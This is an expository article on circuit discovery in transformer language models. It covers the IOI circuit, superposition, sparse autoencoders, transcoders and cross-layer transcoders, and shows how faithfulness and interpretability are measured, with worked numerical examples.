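# Circuit discovery in neural networks using sparse replacement models

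## Circuits, dense components and what a sparse replacement changes

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations. It looks for the small set of internal parts that produces a given behaviour, and for the connections among them. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the obvious parts are attention heads and MLP layers. These are hard to build circuits from because each does many unrelated jobs. Researchers have therefore tried training substitutes for them, made of many simple units of which only a few are active at a time, and tracing the circuit through those units. A network with these substitutes in place is called a sparse replacement model.

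A circuit found in a sparse replacement may be no smaller or clearer than one made of the original network's dense components. It may also describe the replacement well but the original network poorly.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it with a linear projection and adds a result back in. A layer has an attention part and then an MLP part. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

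$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since every step is an addition, the last vector is simply the embedding of the token plus the output of every attention and MLP layer along the way. The model turns that vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. Circuit work depends on this sum, because one can ask how much each term contributed to a given logit. (Normalisation steps between the layers complicate the picture. Up to a scale factor that varies with the input, they fold into the neighbouring weights.)

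The MLP layer processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied separately to each entry of $W_1 h + b_1$. These entries are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Attention heads do the moving between positions. A head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for every position $j$, takes a weighted average of these with weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$ before adding the result at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues collapse the steps into one line:

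$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V,$$

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The QK part determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV part determines what it copies from them and in what form it writes the copy. Because the two are separate matrices, a complete account of a head has to explain both. Taking the weights $A_{ij}$ as given leaves the QK part unexplained.

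### Finding a circuit by knocking parts out

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Running a circuit alone requires switching off, or ablating, everything outside it. Setting the outside nodes to zero is crude and gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, since later parts of the network may depend on a node's usual output as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces a node's output with its average over a set of reference inputs and so removes only the information that varies.

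Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it had on another specific input, and measures how much the answer changes. Path patching restricts this to one route, so that only a chosen later component receives the changed value and everything else receives the original.

Their test case, indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard one. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference between them is 3.56. For the reference inputs, Wang and colleagues filled the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition that reveals the answer.

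The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching from each head to the logits. They found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), that raise the logit of the right name. These Name Mover heads attend to a name and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' OV matrices alone. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Patching the Name Movers' queries showed that they attend to Mary because four S-Inhibition heads steer their attention away from the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. In effect, the circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

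The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the logit of the right answer and eight backups, and uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. It is faithful in the behavioural sense because, when run alone, it gets a logit difference within 0.46 of the whole model's and so keeps 87% of the performance.

A small gap between circuit and model does not show that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. A reduced circuit without the backups and the negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, but it was less complete, because the same knockouts hurt it much more than they hurt the model. Even for the 26-head circuit, a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal from both circuit and model widened the gap to as much as 3.09,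 or 87% of the original logit difference.

A larger gap is that Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those layers together destroyed the behaviour. The best-known circuit in the field therefore covers the attention heads but does not explain what the MLP half of each layer does.

### Superposition

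Tracing a circuit through individual MLP neurons is hard, mostly because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (directions that each stand for one concept) than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, by the pigeonhole principle.

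*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a model small enough to work through by hand. It squeezes a list of feature values $f$ into fewer neurons and tries to get them back. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025),

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Take three features and two neurons, let $b$ be zero, and point the features 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The matrix $W^\top W$ then has ones on the diagonal and $-\tfrac12$ everywhere else. Those off-diagonal entries are interference.

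Suppose only the first feature is on, with value 1. The read-back is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ before ReLU and $(1, 0, 0)$ after it, which matches the input exactly. With the first two features on, the result is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which has the right features at half strength. With all three on, the directions cancel and the result is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same trade-off in general terms, in which the nonlinearity suppresses rare, small interference but shrinks the true values. The first neuron takes the value 1 for one feature and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the other two, so it can't be named after a single concept.

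It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls superposition a hypothesis and points out that neurons with several meanings can also arise when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. The practical problem is the same in either case. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) observes that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for. A circuit traced through individual neurons therefore becomes intractably large. Treating the whole MLP layer as a single node keeps the graph small but doesn't show what the layer computes.

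Heads have the same problem in a milder form. The S-Inhibition heads carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name, so a circuit node for one of them, such as head 8.6, does not separate the two signals. Wang and colleagues had to build a series of altered prompts to separate them. Some researchers suspect a worse problem called attention superposition, in which one unit of attention behaviour is spread over several heads and each head holds several units.

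### Swapping in a sparse substitute

*Toy Models of Superposition* hypothesizes that real networks are, in some sense, noisily simulating larger and much sparser ones. If so, one could try to build the larger network.

The recipe starts by running the original model on a lot of text and recording what goes into a component, $x$, and what comes out, $y$. One then trains a wide network with a single hidden layer to predict the output from the input:

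$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal L$ penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes the sum of the sizes of the unit activations $z$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The sum is a proxy for the number of active units, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. Some designs avoid the proxy by keeping only the $k$ largest activations. When the component is an MLP layer, the substitute is called a transcoder. When the input and output are the same activation, the network is called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it re-expresses a vector rather than imitating a computation.

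A small example shows the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose a substitute has three units that write in the three directions used above, and the component's true output on some token is $(1, 0.1)$. Switching on only the first unit, at 0.9, gives a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the sparsity penalty is 0.18, for a loss of 0.20. Switching on the first two units at about 1.06 and 0.12 reproduces the output exactly, but the penalty is about 0.23. Training at this $\lambda$ therefore favors the single unit, which loses the output's small second coordinate. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the losses are about 0.03 and 0.01, so the exact solution has the lower loss. Nothing in the network determines which $\lambda$ is right. The single unit is at 0.9 rather than 1 because the penalty on size shrinks activations, a known defect of this loss that later designs try to repair.

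Once the substitute is in place, tracing becomes much easier. A unit reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction back. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct effect of an earlier unit $a$ on the input of a later unit $b$ at the same position is

$$z_a \,\bigl(w_{\text{in},b}\cdot w_{\text{out},a}\bigr).$$

If unit $a$ has activation $z_a = 0.9$ and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 0.45. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only $z_a$ changes with the prompt. With a dense MLP layer in the middle, effects don't factor this cleanly, because each one passes through thousands of neurons that are all partly active.

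### What "cleaner" can mean

A paper's claim that replacement gives cleaner circuits can mean any of four things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Size, measured in nodes or edges, is the easiest property of two circuits to compare. The comparison means little unless both circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well, since deleting components makes any circuit smaller. The type of component matters too, because 26 attention heads and 26 sparse units are not the same amount of explanation. Scope also matters, because circuits traced through replacement models usually explain one prompt each and so have less to explain than the IOI circuit, which covers a whole family of sentences.

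The units may also be easier to interpret, in that a person can tell what a unit stands for from the texts where it fires. Many people would reasonably prefer 200 readable units to 26 opaque heads. However, readability is a property of the explanation, and Barez and colleagues complain that the field rewards explanations for being persuasive more than for matching the model.

No sparse replacement reproduces its target exactly. The analyst can let the error damage the model's output, or can add it back and represent it in the graph as an error node. A graph may have few units only because much of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

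The last sense, and the hardest to test, is agreement with the original model's own mechanism. The loss above measures only whether the outputs are right on the training text, so the substitute may produce them by a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, which makes it hard to regard any one set as *the* units of the network. Better evidence comes from changing a unit, predicting from the circuit what the original model will do, and checking whether it does.

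Four measures recur in this literature, and none of them reaches that last sense directly. L0 is the number of non-zero units, usually the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average output $\bar y$. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. Both numbers describe the substitute by itself. To see what the swap does to the whole model, one compares next-token predictions before and after it. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which the most likely token stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

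$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

takes in the entire distribution, with $p$ for the original model, $q$ for the replacement and $t$ running over the vocabulary.

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can disagree badly. Suppose the original model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4. A replacement that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has the same top token, but its KL divergence is about 0.31. A replacement that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a different top token, though its divergence is only about 0.02. Low FVU and L0 don't guarantee that a replacement is useful either. According to Barez and colleagues, SAE designs that improve sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably do better in downstream tests.

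### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) give a more specific reason to distrust a single faithfulness score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, they tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They grouped prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then counted how often the circuit's answer matched the model's in each group.

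On IOI in GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods, all tested under mean ablation, agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The 26-head circuit scored 0.956 for behavioural faithfulness, on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model 1, yet it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so those prompts have little effect on an average score. The automated methods missed most of the errors even though their target was the KL divergence from the model's own outputs, which in principle covers the prompts the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

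Because the model's errors might mostly be close calls that any slight disturbance would flip, Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. Several gaps on other tasks shrank, but those on IOI persisted. The results also depend on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced the outside nodes with values from another prompt instead of averages, the 26-head circuit matched 40.6% of the errors, while its faithfulness score dropped to 0.644. The pattern is not universal, since one automated circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers on a task about completing the documentation of Python functions.

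All of these circuits consist of ordinary heads and edges, with no replacement involved. But a replacement that drops small terms to lower its sparsity penalty, as in the example with $\lambda = 0.2$, seems, if anything, more likely to fail in the same way, because small terms decide close cases.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by adding 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, to the 26-head circuit. On fresh prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same shape reached a median of 29%. Many of the 137 newly explained errors depended on the object being given in the sentence, which the three-step recipe for IOI does not mention. When the researchers replaced the added heads' input from that word with the input they would have received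 from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

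## Sparse feature circuits and the first MLP transcoders

Two papers from the first half of 2024 argued that sparse units give cleaner circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept every layer of the model and used SAEs to split its activations into features. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP layers with transcoders. Although the SAE approach replaces no computation, it produced the best-known comparison between features and neurons, and its handling of MLP layers shows why researchers wanted transcoders.

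### SAE features as circuit nodes

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the embeddings and, in every layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and it splits an activation $x$ into

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

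where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Because $\epsilon(x)$ is simply the leftover, the right-hand side equals $x$ exactly, and writing it into the network changes no output. But each $f_i$ and each $\epsilon$ is now a variable that one can alter, so each can be a node in a circuit.

The SAEs' reconstruction errors were not small. The SAEs explained 85 to 99% of the variance in MLP outputs and 83 to 92% in attention outputs. Dropping the error from a single residual-stream SAE raised the model's next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

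To decide which nodes matter, the researchers used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch), with a metric $m$ equal to the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ under activation patching:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

One extra run per node is far too slow with this many features. A cheap estimate multiplies the gradient of $m$ at the clean value by the change in $a$. It worked well for most nodes but came out too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two values:

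$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\Bigr)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9\}.$$

Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate from that gradient is also zero. Of the ten points (2, 1.8, ..., 0.2), five lie above the threshold and have gradient 1, and the other five have gradient 0. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, which is 2, gives the correct effect of 1.

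Nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold go into the circuit. A similar approximation scores the edges by estimating how much a change in one node affects $m$ through another.

### The comparison with neurons

The test was subject-verb agreement, in four versions of increasing awkwardness, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Marks and colleagues measured behavioural faithfulness as

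$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node mean-ablated. They used held-out sentences and skipped the first third of the network, since early nodes tend to respond to specific words that the held-out sentences may not contain.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, while accounting for half took around 1,500 neurons. In the 2025 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B, a larger Google model with publicly available SAEs. For that model, the figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons.

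These numbers depend a lot on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues define a neuron as a "basis-aligned direction" in the model's activations, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity", which means one entry of an activation vector. In another experiment in the same paper, they took neurons from the MLPs, the residual stream at the end of each layer and the output projection of attention. The MLP neurons were probably entries of the MLP's output, since the SAEs were applied there, although the researchers don't say so explicitly. That would make the baseline quite different from the hidden neurons inside an MLP layer. Hidden neurons pass through the nonlinearity one at a time, so there is some reason to expect structure to line up with them. There is much less reason to expect this of single entries in the residual stream. Later work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the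 Neuron Basis*, reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on the same benchmark.

Part of the advantage in size comes from error nodes, which are unreadable and count as one node each even though each is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node can't fairly be compared with a neuron. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach.

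The completeness result is harder to explain away. Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

How many nodes a circuit needs also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a follow-up forum post, describes choosing features by training a mask that switches them on or off, instead of applying a threshold to their estimated effects. One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

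### What people could read in the circuits

Human raters found the features easier to understand than the neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, features from an agreement circuit averaged 62.3, random features averaged 52.8, and neurons from the matching neuron circuit averaged 30.2. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the general public might have given different scores.

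But the circuits that people examined were much smaller than those used in the main comparison. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, with a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that the circuit accounted for about a fifth of the model's behaviour. Some features in that circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. More than 85% of the features also appeared in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), which suggests the model handles both constructions in much the same way.

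Editing the model gives better evidence that the features belong to it. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. The researchers inspected all 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Marks and colleagues added in 2025 that ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. In Gemma, the same edit raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and reaching 95.0% required retraining the classifier. These edits test whether the features are labeled correctly, but they don't test the edges between features.

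### Why an SAE leaves the nonlinearity in the way

Suppose one wants to know how a feature before an MLP layer affects an SAE feature after it. Let the earlier feature have direction $v$, and let the later one read direction $w$ of the MLP's output. The gradient from one to the other is

$$w^\top W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\sigma'(W_1 x + b_1)\bigr)\,W_1 v.$$

The middle factor contains the slope of every neuron in the layer at the current input $x$. An SAE can describe the MLP's output, but it acts after the layer's nonlinearity and does not simplify the nonlinearity itself.

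The connection between two features can vary from prompt to prompt even if it runs through only two ReLU neurons. Suppose the earlier feature raises the input of both neurons by 1, and the first neuron connects to the later feature with weight $+1$ and the second with weight $-1$. The connection is then $+1$ on prompts where only the first neuron is on, $-1$ where only the second is on, and zero where both are on. An average over many prompts could be near zero even if the connection is strong on most of them.

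In a more natural example from Dunefsky and colleagues, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one input. This doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Answering either question with SAEs requires testing many more inputs, because the connection is specific to each input.

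A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer itself, so that no dense neurons stand between an earlier feature and a later one.

### Splitting a connection in two

The activation of a later transcoder feature $b$ is

$$z_b = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{in},b}\cdot x + \beta_b),$$

where $\beta_b$ is a constant. If the feature is active, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged and one can ignore it. Since $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, the earlier MLP layer contributes $w_{\text{in},b}\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{earlier}})$. Replacing that MLP with its transcoder gives, up to a constant,

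$$w_{\text{in},b}\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{earlier}}) \approx \sum_a \underbrace{z_a}_{\text{input-dependent}}\;\underbrace{(w_{\text{out},a}\cdot w_{\text{in},b})}_{\text{input-invariant}}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one earlier feature $a$. Computing the second factor, the decoder vector times the encoder vector, does not require running the model.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, feature $a$ writes $(2, 0, 1)$, and feature $b$ reads $(0.5, 1, -0.4)$. Their dot product is $1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$ on every prompt. If $a$ is active at 3, it contributes 1.8 to $b$. If everything else, including the constant, adds up to $-1$, then $b$ fires at 0.8. On another prompt, $a$ is active at 0.5 and contributes only 0.3, so $b$ stays off if the rest still adds up to $-1$. The connection is the same on both prompts, so it doesn't determine by itself when $b$ fires.

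Because the fixed factor is a property of the transcoders, it describes the model only as well as they approximate it. For each input, Dunefsky and colleagues also estimate the scale factor that normalisation introduces, then treat it as a constant. Two features can have a large dot product without ever being active in the same text.

The researchers turned this into a search that starts from one feature on one prompt. They compute the contributions of all earlier features and heads to it, keep the largest, repeat the step for those, and merge the resulting paths into a graph. They can also compare a feature's encoder with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which they call a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all common surname endings.

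To check that they weren't just reading meaning into the results, they picked nine features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responds to without looking at the text. For one feature, the search led to a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and they correctly guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. By their own scoring, five guesses succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. One of the successes was predicting that a feature would be largely uninterpretable.

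The same exercise gave direct evidence of unfaithfulness. One feature responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". After Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the distinction was lost. Under the same replacement, the semicolon feature's activation on a citation dropped from about 12 to about 5. A circuit traced through these transcoders would show reasonably well which word matters but would poorly capture the role of the grammar around it.

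### Transcoders against SAEs

Transcoders would be of little use for finding circuits if they were much less sparse or accurate than SAEs, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two in one layer each of GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained both with 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, on 60 million tokens of web text, at several strengths of the sparsity penalty. They then replaced the MLP's output with the output of each transcoder or SAE and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens.

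At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well. Even matching SAEs is a good result, since transcoders have the harder task.

This test is not very demanding, though. The plots for all three models also mark the loss with the MLP layer mean-ablated, yet their whole scale covers only about a tenth of a nat. As with IOI, removing a single MLP layer does little harm, so even a mediocre substitute would look acceptable. Replacing many layers at once is harder, as the "caught" feature illustrates.

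To compare readability, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which was which. The SAE was trained on the MLP's input, so both sets of features were computed from the same vectors. The two networks were close in sparsity (44 and 48 active features per token) and in loss (3.35 and 3.36 nats).

| Judgement | Transcoder features | SAE features |
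|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features of each type, that result is a tie. The difference was larger within the interpretable group, where 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied this behavior in 2023. They had shown that the MLP in layer 10 plays an important role and had examined its individual neurons, according to Dunefsky and colleagues.

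The transcoder search on a single prompt found the same outline. The most important features were in layer 10, and earlier features activated them through head 9.1. Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 prompts of this form, with start years from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the layer-10 features whose activation varied most. They looked for the first-layer features with the strongest input-invariant connection to these through head 9.1, and found two-digit numbers among those features' top de-embedding tokens. This is striking because the connections are calculated without prompts, and only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

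The researchers computed how much each layer-10 feature raises or lowers the logit of every two-digit year. Each of the three most variable features raises the logits of years later than the ones that activate it most, and lowers the logits of earlier years. This suggests a simple mechanism in which a few features each respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow. The neuron-level analysis had not produced such a compact description.

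They checked it with a score from the original study. For a start year $y$, with probabilities taken over the two-digit years only, the score is

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'},$$

averaged over the 100 prompts. They kept the $k$ most variable transcoder features in layer 10, set the rest to zero, and did the same with the layer's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. Then, at the 24th feature, the transcoder's score dropped sharply. That feature raised all years about equally, and the researchers also plotted the results with it removed. Even the full transcoder did not reach the original model's score.

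The comparison is more appropriate than the neuron baseline in *Sparse Feature Circuits* because it uses the neurons of an actual MLP layer. Still, setting units to zero probably favours the transcoder, because most of its features are already zero on any given prompt, whereas most neurons are at least slightly active. Ranking neurons by variance may also miss the most useful ones. The test runs with the transcoder in place, so it shows that the replacement can solve the task with a few features. Dunefsky and colleagues accordingly present the mechanism as a way the original layer may approximately work.

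### Attention patterns taken as given

Each of these transcoders covers a single MLP layer, unlike the cross-layer transcoders that came later, and attention stays as it was. A connection from feature $a$ at position $j$ to feature $b$ at position $i$ through one head is

$$z_a\,A_{ij}\,\bigl(w_{\text{in},b}^\top W_{OV}\,w_{\text{out},a}\bigr).$$

The part in brackets is input-invariant, as before. But the attention weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the input in a complicated way, and Dunefsky and colleagues take its value from the prompt and hold it fixed. In the greater-than circuit, researchers can therefore use the transcoders to trace what head 9.1 carries from the start year to the last position, but not to explain why the head attends to the start year.

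## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

When every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear in many of them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a circuit traced through single-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge such chains. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model, 18L, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used the CLTs to draw graphs of the computation behind single next-token predictions.

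The repetition probably occurs because the original network amplifies the same information at several layers. In many models, including 18L, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks what earlier layers wrote, so later layers must keep amplifying that information for it to stay usable. Single-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a CLT can represent all the rounds with one feature.

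### The architecture and its loss

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at the input of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the output of that MLP. The CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each feature has a single encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so a feature in the first layer helps to rebuild every MLP output in the network. Training minimises

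$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\bigr),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings chosen by the researchers.

The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features. If $c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert$ is 4, an activation of 0.5 adds $0.96\lambda$ to the penalty and an activation of 1 adds $0.999\lambda$. Under the older penalty on size, the second activation would add twice as much as the first.

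Because the sparsity penalty levels off, it also favours merged features. A feature that writes to ten layers adds at most 1 to the penalty, while ten features that each write to a single layer can add up to 10. This makes circuits compact, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that it also rewards CLTs for leaving out intermediate steps in the original model's computation.

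CLTs take a lot of compute to train. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours. Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 features active per token across all layers. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features.

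### Replacing every MLP at once

The most direct use of a CLT is to run the model with the CLT in place of all the MLPs, while the model computes attention as usual. This is a hard test because the errors accumulate. After the first few layers, the CLT receives inputs altered by its own earlier errors, and it was not trained on such inputs.

On a varied set of prompts, the replacement model with the largest CLT for 18L predicted the same top token as the original model 50% of the time. Larger CLTs matched more often than smaller ones, and CLTs matched more often than single-layer transcoders. To leave out trivial predictions, the researchers used only prompts that 18L completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. This selection also removes every prompt that 18L gets wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces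 18L's mistakes, which is where the IOI circuits did worst.

### The local replacement model

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original model half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study.

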